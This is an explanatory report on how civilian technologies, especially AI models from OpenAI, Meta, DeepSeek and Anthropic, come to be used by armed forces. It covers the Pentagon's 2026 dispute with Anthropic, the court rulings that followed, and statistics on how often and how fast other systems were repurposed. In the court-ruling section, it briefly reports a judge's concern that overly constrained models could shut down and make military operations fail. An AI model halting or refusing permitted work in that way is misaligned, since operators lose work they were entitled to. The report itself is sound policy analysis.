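| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 | Licence ban on military use | New model under a licence with no limits on purpose, January 2025 | Vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco, February 2025 | 15 months |

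Only OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek banned military use outright. Each lifted the ban, or made an exception for its own country's forces, within 20 months of the release in the table. xAI and Mistral had no known ban, so their military work counts as dual use rather than repurposing. Google and Anthropic fall in between, because their rules prohibited certain uses but did not exclude military customers.

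Google adopted its rule in response to employee protests in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's software to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that were narrower than the military ban many people remember. It ruled out weapons but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

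The companies gave different reasons for changing their rules. OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy that allowed national security uses it considered beneficial, such as its work with DARPA on securing open-source software. Google's executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Meta argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the standard.

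Announced deals followed the rule changes quickly. Google signed with the Pentagon five months after dropping its limits, and Meta named its defence partners on the day it announced the exception. This timing suggests the companies changed their rules with defence customers in mind. But a company has good reason to hide a deal that its own policy forbids, so some deals may have been made before the rules changed.

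The lags also depend on the starting date. OpenAI let selected developers use its GPT-3 model from June 2020, and counting from then would add almost two and a half years to its lag. Google's date is probably later than the first actual use, since agencies often test software before they sign a large contract.

### The July 2025 contracts

Fortune (2024) reported that in November 2024 much of the American military's work with generative AI still seemed to consist of small projects and tests. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would help build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon didn't specify the missions.

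The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that the news organisation obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and one shared clause listed autonomous systems as an area for refining the models.

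The companies also took on work that goes well beyond selling software. They agreed to:

- brief officials on how their models perform and what future ones might do;
- advise on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI;
- join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations;
- forecast the risks of their own products.

In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and threats to guide their development work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. The Pentagon reasoned that developers know best what their next models will be able to do. Outside testing would address Khlaaf's concern while still letting the Pentagon draw on developers' knowledge.

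The companies first offered the general models behind these prototypes to the public for writing, coding and search, then put them to military use. The prototypes themselves were not repurposed, because the contracts gave them a military purpose from the start.

Later amendments added deliverables, which the government redacted. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including with combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. It also has a section on "System Oversight", which is fully redacted. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but the comparison is incomplete because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks. In two other documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts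 released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was already a military supplier when the dispute began. The Pentagon started using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A Pentagon agency cleared the company to support top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025, the military used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers.

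Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. The dispute over these limits then unfolded over about six months:

- **Autumn 2025.** The Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for military staff. The Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits.
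- **9 January 2026.** Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon as secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services.
- **24 February.** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
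- **26 February.** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February.** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a new contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

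OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks on the day of the deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says its contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the wording it published in February barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Such a limit would loosen if officials relaxed that policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that stayed fixed.

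In May 2026 the Pentagon signed further agreements for classified networks. DW counted seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle as the eighth and reports that the agreed scope is "lawful operational use".

Anthropic's 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the designation and the related bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that threat came from the government's power over other companies' dealings with Anthropic, a power that ordinary customers do not have.

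### The argument over who sets the limits

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders, not the company that sells a tool, should decide how the armed forces use it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon's position also implied that the two limits were unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD.

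Michael also gave practical reasons. He said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and the government did not dispute this in court.

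Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will be available.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human control, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that existing surveillance law was not written for AI. For example, an agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, but combining millions of them used to take more analysts than any agency had. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

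If Parnell described the Pentagon's intentions correctly, the two limits would have restricted little of what it planned to do at the time. In that case, the disagreement was mostly about future uses and who could change the rule. "All lawful uses" lets Congress, the president and the Pentagon's lawyers change what is allowed, while a fixed list gives the developer a say. Supporters of the "all lawful uses" standard can point out that voters didn't elect Anthropic, while those who prefer a fixed list can point to the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which a secret court had approved as lawful.

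Under either approach, the developer can do little to enforce its limits. Claude's commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model once it is installed. The two limits were therefore promises by the customer with no inspector to check them, much like India's promise to use the CIRUS reactor peacefully.

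Events during the phase-out showed that a developer may know little about how its model is used. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Using Claude to identify targets would not by itself have broken either limit if a human decided whether to strike.

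### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress assigned challenges under one of them to a single appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. The appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

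The final rulings also went in opposite directions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling in detail.

| Issue | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
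| Anthropic's conduct | Open insistence on contract terms is not sabotage | Training limits into a model can count as manipulation, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Advance notice | Required, and its absence was unlawful | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation cancelled and wider bans blocked | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

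Lin found that the government's justification rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael and had shifted during the case. Officials first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. After the company showed it had no such access, they argued that it might tamper with a future version. Lin also asked why officials would keep negotiating with a company they considered a saboteur and discussing work with its new Mythos model. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, but in her view it could not use a security law to punish a critic.

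The appeals court's majority thought the risk in future versions was enough. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes each new model through training and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". He accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he also said overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail.

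In dissent, Judge Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Under the majority's reading, a developer can count as a security risk for openly restricting military use.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but that they didn't control the broader law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech and notice from largely the same events. Lin also considered more government actions, including the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business.

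### What stands in December 2026

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its information systems, even when a contractor would supply it. The designation under section 3252 is void. Lin's order also blocks both Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic and the actions that eight civilian agencies took to carry out Trump's directive. She ruled against Anthropic on five more agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the order expressly leaves the Pentagon free to switch to another provider.

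On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier injunction was on hold pending the Washington ruling.

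The phase-out has gone ahead regardless. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline of about the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the classified work would move by the following month. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The removal took longer than planned because Claude was built into several systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for sorting and analysing intelligence.

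Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. Its refusal to drop them changed which models the Pentagon uses but probably had little effect on what the Pentagon can do with them, since at least seven other companies have agreed to supply its classified networks. One developer's restriction can still matter if its model is much better than the rest, or if other developers insist on the same limit.

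### Open-weight models in military hands

Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, and Meta could not negotiate with every user. The 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Meta at first gave the parameters only to approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum within about a week.

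In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described a system called ChatBIT in a paper. They had further trained that version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions on military subjects. When Reuters reported on the paper that November, Meta called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The researchers did not say in the paper whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

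Published research is weak evidence of military use. Researchers often adapt a free model because it is convenient, and most prototypes never reach a unit. The known cases are at quite different stages:

| Model | Military use | Stage | Developer's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama | ChatBIT, for questions on military subjects | Research paper, 2024 | Forbidden |
| Llama 2 | Planning electronic jamming, by researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC | Research paper | Forbidden |
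| Llama 3 | Defense Llama, for American defence agencies | Product on offer, November 2024 | Permitted by exception |
| DeepSeek | Norinco's self-driving support vehicle | Product shown to buyers, February 2025 | Depends on the version |
| DeepSeek | Help with treatment plans in Chinese military hospitals | In service by March 2025, non-combat | Depends on the version |

The hospitals meet the standard of a documented use that lasts, but the two research papers don't. Whether the Norinco vehicle meets it is uncertain until an army is known to operate it. Reuters also found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. These are better evidence of demand than a paper, but they don't establish what the army received.

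DeepSeek's licences could do little to stop Norinco from using its models. The licence for R1, released in January 2025, allows use for any purpose, so Norinco needed no permission if it used that model. The licence for DeepSeek's earlier models barred military use. If Norinco used one of those, it broke the licence, but DeepSeek would have had little chance of enforcing the ban against a state arms maker.

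Meta had few options in the ChatBIT case. It could declare the researchers' licence void or sue them, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to rule against the army's institutes, and neither step would delete any copies of the model. It could ask hosting companies to remove models derived from Llama, but that would work only for copies on public sites. It could also withhold its next model, but that would deny it to everyone else who would have used it.

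Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced its exception for American defence agencies. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the exception, but together they make a good argument against the old ban, which kept out American agencies that obey licences but not Chinese researchers who ignored theirs. The argument for keeping such a ban is that it still deters companies such as defence contractors, which would risk a lawsuit and have trouble selling a product built on a forbidden model.

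A developer that runs a model on its own servers has more control, because it can monitor accounts and close them. But C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, reported in July 2026 that some Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train systems for defence. If they saved the models' answers as training data, closing their accounts would not stop them from using those answers.

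Once a closed model runs on a customer's own network, its developer, much like Meta, controls only what it releases next. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements include one with Reflection, a startup that makes open models, so the Pentagon's classified networks may soon run both open and closed models.

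## How often and how fast: estimates from the cases

All three AI developers that began with an outright ban on military use lifted the ban or made an exception to it within 20 months. Three companies are too few to give a firm rate, and other groups of civilian systems were diverted from their original purposes far less often.

### Which groups can give a rate

We can use four groups of cases to estimate how often civilian technologies change use: countries with nuclear power programmes, national pandemic apps, the EU's border databases, and the driving-licence archives of the 50 American states. The first three were not selected for having changed use, and the fourth covers every state.

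The cases of consumer drones, civilian GPS receivers, communications networks and photos copied from the web can show how quickly military or police use followed, but not how often it happens, because there is no matching list of products that armies and police ignored.

The AI developers are a borderline group. The three with bans belong to a set of seven prominent companies, all of which ended up with military work. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) provides a better starting list because it covers the rules of 30 developers as of April 2024, whether or not those developers worked with armed forces. Seven of the 30 explicitly prohibited weapons-related content: AI2, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. At least four of those seven (57%) had military or defence-industry work by February 2025.

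That 57% doesn't measure how often models are repurposed, because a developer can ban weapons content and still sell translation software to an army. The list of seven is probably incomplete, because Klyman read a developer's model licence only if its terms of service contained no rules on use. That may be why the list omits DeepSeek, whose early licence barred military use.

The event counted also differs from group to group. For nuclear power, it is a government's decision to pursue weapons, and governments can do that without using their power stations. India's first device, for example, used plutonium from a research reactor. The nuclear share is therefore an upper estimate of how often power programmes themselves changed purpose.

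### Shares and exact intervals

| Group | Event | Cases | Events | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a nuclear power programme | Later pursued weapons | 33 | 5 | 15% | 5% to 32% |
| National pandemic apps | Police or coercive use | 50 | 2 | 4% | 0.5% to 14% |
| EU border databases | Police access added later | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| State licence-photo archives | Federal face searches allowed or requested | 50 | 27 | 54% | 39% to 68% |
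| AI developers that began with a military ban | Ban lifted or exception made | 3 | 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |

The intervals come directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of events. If the true share for the nuclear group were 5%, five or more events among 33 countries would occur about 2.5% of the time. If the true share were 32%, five or fewer would be equally unlikely. Shares between those limits fit the data reasonably well.

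The nuclear group also gives an annual rate. Miller recorded four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years with a reactor operating or under construction:

- annual hazard = 4 / 780 = 0.51%, with an interval of roughly 0.14% to 1.3%
- chance within 30 years = 1 − (1 − 0.0051)^30 = 14%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 33%

Some of those countries would have sought a bomb anyway. Countries with no reactor built or under way started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.20% a year, or 6% over 30 years. That leaves a gap of about eight percentage points between countries with and without a power programme, and industrial capacity accounts for much of it in Miller's models.

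These intervals allow only for chance, not for secret uses or doubtful classifications. In small groups, reclassifying one case can change the share considerably. For example, Iran had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began. If Iran is not counted as having had a power programme, the nuclear share falls to 4 of 32, or 12.5%.

### How the choice of list moves the figure

The 4% for pandemic apps depends on which apps belong in the group. Several organisations counted them, with very different results:

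| Count | Apps | Share if two changed use |
|---|---|---|
| National contact-tracing apps | 50 | 4% |
| Contact-tracing apps in a journalists' database | 108 | 1.9% |
| Contact-tracing apps in 94 countries | 159 | 1.3% |
| All COVID-19 iPhone apps in 98 countries, October 2020 | 493 | 0.4% |

The figure of 108 comes from The Correspondent's *So what have we gained from all these contact tracing apps*, which also included systems that companies ran for their own staff. The figure of 159 comes from Comparitech's *Contact-tracing app adoption by country*, and the figure of 493 comes from Stanford PACS's *Digital Surveillance COVID Report* (2021).

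The lower percentages in the table are somewhat understated, because a longer list should also include more events. Adding COVIDSafe, Western Australia's check-in app and Germany's Luca would make five cases, or 1% of the 493, although Luca came out after that count. The defensible range is therefore about 1% to 6%, so the share is low on any of these lists.

Counting countries instead of apps gives a higher rate. The Ada Lovelace Institute examined only apps that governments had launched, which excludes Luca, a private system. Excluding Luca, three of the institute's 34 countries had a case (9%, with an interval of 2% to 24%). The institute warns that evidence was sparse and that it relied on English-language reporting for much of what happened after launch, so it may have missed cases.

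The choice of list matters even more for the EU databases. Of the five, only Eurodac had a founding law that gave the police no access, so only Eurodac could add police access later, and it did. The rate is one in five counting every database, and one in one counting only those that could have changed. Both rates are correct, but neither is much use for prediction.

Counting only the 21 states that had signed agreements with the FBI by 2019 lowers the licence-photo share to 42%, with an interval of 28% to 57%.

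### Why one average would mislead

The nuclear programmes, apps, EU databases and AI developers together had 11 events in 91 cases, or 12%. The average of the four groups' percentages is 35%, because it gives the three AI developers as much weight as the 50 apps. Including the licence-photo archives raises the pooled rate from 12% to 27%.

None of these averages describes a real population, because each depends on how many cases of each sort happen to have a usable list. Adding a register of 500 unchanged weather databases could push the total below 3%. The intervals for apps (up to 14%) and licence photos (from 39%) don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The groups also ran for different lengths of time, with most apps lasting two or three years and many nuclear programmes lasting decades.

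Comparing annual rates narrows that difference. If the 50 apps ran for an average of two and a half years, the two events occurred over 125 app-years, a rate of 1.6% a year, with an interval of about 0.2% to 6%. That is three times the nuclear rate, but the two intervals overlap widely, so apps may not have been more likely to be turned to military or police use in a given year.

### The lags

Thirteen systems have both a usable starting date and a first military or coercive use:

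| System | Start | First documented use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | March 2020 | Between May and October 2020 | 7 weeks to 7 months |
| DJI's Phantom drone | January 2013 | 2013 | Under 1 year |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | January 2024 | 1.2 years |
| DeepSeek's models | November 2023 | February 2025 | 1.3 years |
| Llama | February 2023 | November 2024 | 1.7 years |
| Magellan's GPS handheld | Late 1980s | 1991 | About 2 years |
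| China's health codes | Early 2020 | June 2022 | About 2.3 years |
| Internet telephony | 2002 | Interception due in 2007 | 5 years |
| Commercial internet access | About 1990 | By 2000 | Up to 10 years |
| Eurodac | January 2003 | July 2015 | 12.5 years |
| CIRUS reactor | July 1960 | May 1974 | 13.8 years |
| Facebook photos | 2004 | Early 2019 | About 15 years |
| Driving-licence photos | Differs by state | 2008 | Decades |

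The lags range from weeks to decades, with a median of about 2.3 years. The median depends heavily on which cases are included. Without the three AI models, it rises to between five and ten years.

Several dates are also uncertain. The best-documented coercive use of China's health codes was at the 2022 protest in Zhengzhou, but police were probably involved earlier. Burke and colleagues found that police in Heilongjiang province sought an upgrade in February 2022 that would let them search anyone's test results nationwide. Civil Service College's *Contact Tracing Tech Across the Data Life Cycle* cites a New York Times analysis of one app's code, which found that the app sent users' locations and identifying numbers to a server and shared data with the police. If the health codes worked that way from the start, their lag was close to zero, and the median of the 13 would be about two years.

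### Counting systems that have not changed

The median of 2.3 years covers only the systems that changed use. It leaves out those that haven't changed yet or never will, so it isn't the time a typical civilian system takes to change.

A survival curve corrects this by tracking the share of a group that remains unchanged over time. Each time a system changes, the analyst divides the number still unchanged by the number under observation just before the change, then multiplies that fraction by the fractions from all earlier changes. As with the annual hazard, an unchanged system counts only for the years in which someone observed it.

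The nuclear group is large enough to show the method. Measured from the start of construction on a power reactor, India began weapons work in the same year, Pakistan after about six years, Brazil after about seven and Argentina after about ten. Iran's programme began somewhere between five and thirteen years after construction did. If all 28 other countries remained under observation until then, the curve falls like this:

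- after India: 32/33 = 97% unchanged
- after Pakistan: 97% × 31/32 = 94%
- after Brazil: 94% × 30/31 = 91%
- after Argentina and Iran: 91% × 28/30 = 85%

A few countries abandoned or closed their programmes within about ten years. Removing them at that point lowers the last figure only to 84%.

Among the five countries that pursued weapons, the median lag was six or seven years. The whole group has no median lag because the estimated share pursuing weapons never reaches 50%. Of the 28 countries that did not pursue weapons, 15 kept their programmes for at least 30 years. An official who knew only about those five would expect a weapons effort within a decade, but most of the programmes did not lead to one.

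The curve also flattens after about year 13. Either the risk is higher in the early years, or the countries most interested in a bomb acted soon after they began building reactors. A constant rate of 0.51% a year gives nearly the same total after 30 years but spreads the events evenly, so it would understate the risk of a new programme and overstate that of an old one.

### Whether lags have shortened

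The seven systems in the lag table that started before 2005 have a median lag of 12.5 years. The six that started in 2013 or later have a median lag of a little over one year, which looks like a tenfold acceleration.

Much of the apparent shortening of lags arises because slow changes to recent systems have not happened yet. By December 2026, nobody could have observed a lag of more than about four years for ChatGPT or seven for a pandemic app.

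A fairer comparison covers whole groups over the same number of years after launch. Within three years, one of the 33 nuclear programmes had changed use (3%), compared with two of the 50 pandemic apps (4%). Most of the nuclear programmes began between the 1950s and the 1980s, and the apps began in 2020, so this comparison gives no sign that change has become faster. But reactors and phone apps differ in so many other ways that it can't rule that out.

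Better records could also make recent lags look shorter. Archived web pages show the month an AI company changed its rules. But secret uses still come to light late. ICE's 2008 contract for Rhode Island's licence photos became known only in 2022. A similar contract that began in 2024 may still be missing from the record.

Research on how technologies spread gives another check. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after their invention, with newer ones arriving sooner. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies. They estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the shape of its usage curve. According to their summary, the lag fell from about 50 years for technologies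 invented before 1950 to about 15 for those invented after 2000.

Across the whole period, lags shortened by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. At that pace they would fall by 28% over 30 years, far less than the tenfold drop in the lag table. For inventions after 1990, lags shortened by 5.7% a year, which would cut them by 82% over 30 years.

That steeper figure rests on only three technologies, the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks, and has the same calendar problem. Fink and colleagues put the average lag for 4G at two years, but their data cover 32 countries and end in 2023, so a country where 4G arrives later can't raise the average. They could use only 57% of their estimates overall, because the rest were implausible or imprecise.

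Adoption speed also depended more on the type of technology than on the country. Solar cells and kidney transplants both date from 1954, but solar power took 56 years to reach the average country in the data, while transplants took 14. Civilian adoption has probably become faster, which gives armies and police more systems to take up sooner, but that doesn't mean a given system is now more likely to be turned to military or police use.

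### Technologies that nobody took up

Histories of repurposing leave out opportunities that governments passed over. Some researchers have collected these cases, which are a useful check on the famous examples. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists technologies that states delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, weather control and nuclear-powered aircraft. He reports that governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. He also argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that exist are easier to remember than those that were never built.

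AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, takes a similar approach in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. The group had investigated three cases in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists others, such as the use of nuclear explosives in construction, as plausible but not investigated. The group concludes in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that social norms can strongly discourage a technology, especially when enforceable regulation backs them.

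The compilers of these lists looked for restraint, so the lists have the opposite bias from the literature on function creep and can't be used to estimate a rate either. Most of their cases also concern whether anyone built or adopted a technology at all, not whether an army took over a civilian one. The lists do show that a strong incentive doesn't guarantee use.

Groups with a known total number of cases give better evidence of restraint than a count of famous cases, which would omit both examples below. Singapore's police had legal access to TraceTogether data for three years and made no request for it under the new law. Fifteen countries with nuclear power programmes built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring weapons.

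### One system or a thousand deployments

A small annual rate can produce many changes when a system is in use in many places. Suppose each of 1,000 deployments has a 1% chance of changing in a year:

| | One deployment | 1,000 independent deployments | 1,000 that change together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected changes in a year | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one change | 1% | 99.996% | 1% |

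The middle column follows from 1 − 0.99^1000, which assumes that the deployments are independent. In that case, the number of changes will usually lie between 4 and 17 a year, and a year with none is almost impossible. If one decision controls all the deployments, such as a statute that opens every regional database, all 1,000 change together in one year out of 100 on average, and none change in the other years. The expected number is ten a year in both cases, so the average doesn't show whether changes will come steadily or all at once.

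Real systems fall between these extremes because separate police forces may share a national law, and a war can lead many buyers to make the same decision.

The nuclear figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors, and seven already had nuclear weapons. At 0.51% a year, each of the other 24 would have about a 5% chance of starting a weapons programme within ten years, and the chance that at least one would is about 71%. Between 2001 and 2009, the last nine years in Miller's country lists, none started one. At the estimated rate, that would happen by chance about one time in three, so nine years is too short a period to prove that the risk has fallen.

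### What may explain the differences

Four features could explain why some groups changed more than others: whether one body controls the system, whether outsiders inspect it, how much conversion costs, and whether a state is buying.

| Group | Share changed | Central control | Outside inspection | Cost of conversion | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 15% | Yes | Yes, in most countries | Very high | Owner or regulator |
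| Pandemic apps | 4% | In about 20 of 50 | Rarely | Low where a server held the data | Operator |
| EU databases | 20% | Yes | By data-protection bodies | Low | Operator |
| Licence photos | 54% | Yes, in each state | Rarely before searches began | Low | Operator |
| AI developers with bans | 100% | Only for models on their own servers | No | Low | Large customer |

No single feature explains how the groups rank. Licence photos and AI models combine low cost with high shares repurposed, but pandemic apps were also cheap to search and were rarely repurposed. Tracing data may have been of little use to detectives. With five groups and four features, many explanations would fit equally well.

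The effects of inspection and cost are especially hard to separate, because nuclear power is the only group with both strict inspection and a very high cost of conversion. The dates don't show whether inspection made the difference. All five countries that turned from power to weapons did so before 1992, when suppliers agreed to demand inspection of all a buyer's sites, but the Cold War ended at about the same time, and few countries of any kind have started weapons programmes since.

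Comparisons within a group are more informative because more of the background stays the same. Among national pandemic apps, the known police cases all involved centralised systems, but governments may have chosen central servers because they wanted more control. In some countries, though, the choice was not entirely the government's. Baker McKenzie's *COVID-19* lists Britain among the countries that started with or were considering some centralisation, and reports that Germany was expected to switch to a decentralised design after more than 300 academics had called for one. The Correspondent says that Google and Apple forced governments to change their plans. By August 2020, 16 nations had built apps on the two companies' system, according to The Markup (2020), and none of the known police cases involves an app built on it.

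The closest comparison is within Germany, where the same police forces and laws applied to both main apps. Police in Mainz obtained names from Luca, which stored check-ins centrally, while the national Corona-Warn-App had no central list of contacts for them to request. The comparison is imperfect because Luca also recorded visits to a named place, which the national app did not need to do.

In a rough comparison of seven AI developers, those with outright bans on military work did not take longer to reach their first known military customer or use. The three with bans took 14, 15 and 20 months. Among the other four, Mistral took 16 months, xAI 20, Google 28 and Anthropic between 10 and 21. The comparison covers only companies that eventually took on military work or had their models used for it, so it leaves out any developer whose ban permanently prevented military use.

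A larger sample would add another confounder, developer size. In Klyman's list, the longest sets of rules mostly belonged to well-known developers. Anthropic prohibited 69 kinds of use and OpenAI 46, while developers of closed models averaged about 20. Prominent companies attract more scrutiny, so they have reason to write detailed rules, and they also attract more defence contracts. A simple count could therefore make it look as if bans caused military work.

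The wording of a ban also affects such a count. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's early policy, which prohibited "military and warfare" uses and high-risk government decisions in law enforcement, criminal justice, migration and asylum. A study that followed only army contracts would miss a change in any of the other areas.

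## Licensing foundation models by stated purpose

OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek could lift or loosen their military bans because they had written the bans themselves. Licensing by stated purpose would give that decision to a regulator. A company would declare what a model is for, the regulator would approve that use, and any other use would need a new approval.

A regulator could require a licence before training, before release or before deployment. Before training, a developer can describe its data and computing power but can't be sure what the model will be able to do. Before release, the developer can test the model but doesn't yet know most of its customers. A customer about to deploy the model can name the task, the people affected and the staff in charge, so a stated purpose is most informative just before deployment.

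Much of the debate about AI licences has concerned licensing models by capability, whatever their purpose. In May 2023, for example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate committee that an agency license models above a certain level of capability.

### Who would hold the licence

| Licence holder | Can control | Can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, safeguards, usage policy, access to models on its own servers | Downloaded copies, or models on a customer's closed network |
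| Deployer, which builds the model into a service or an office's work | The task, the staff and data involved, the records kept | What the model is able to do, or how the next version differs |
| User | The request, and what happens to the answer | The safeguards, or whether anyone keeps records |

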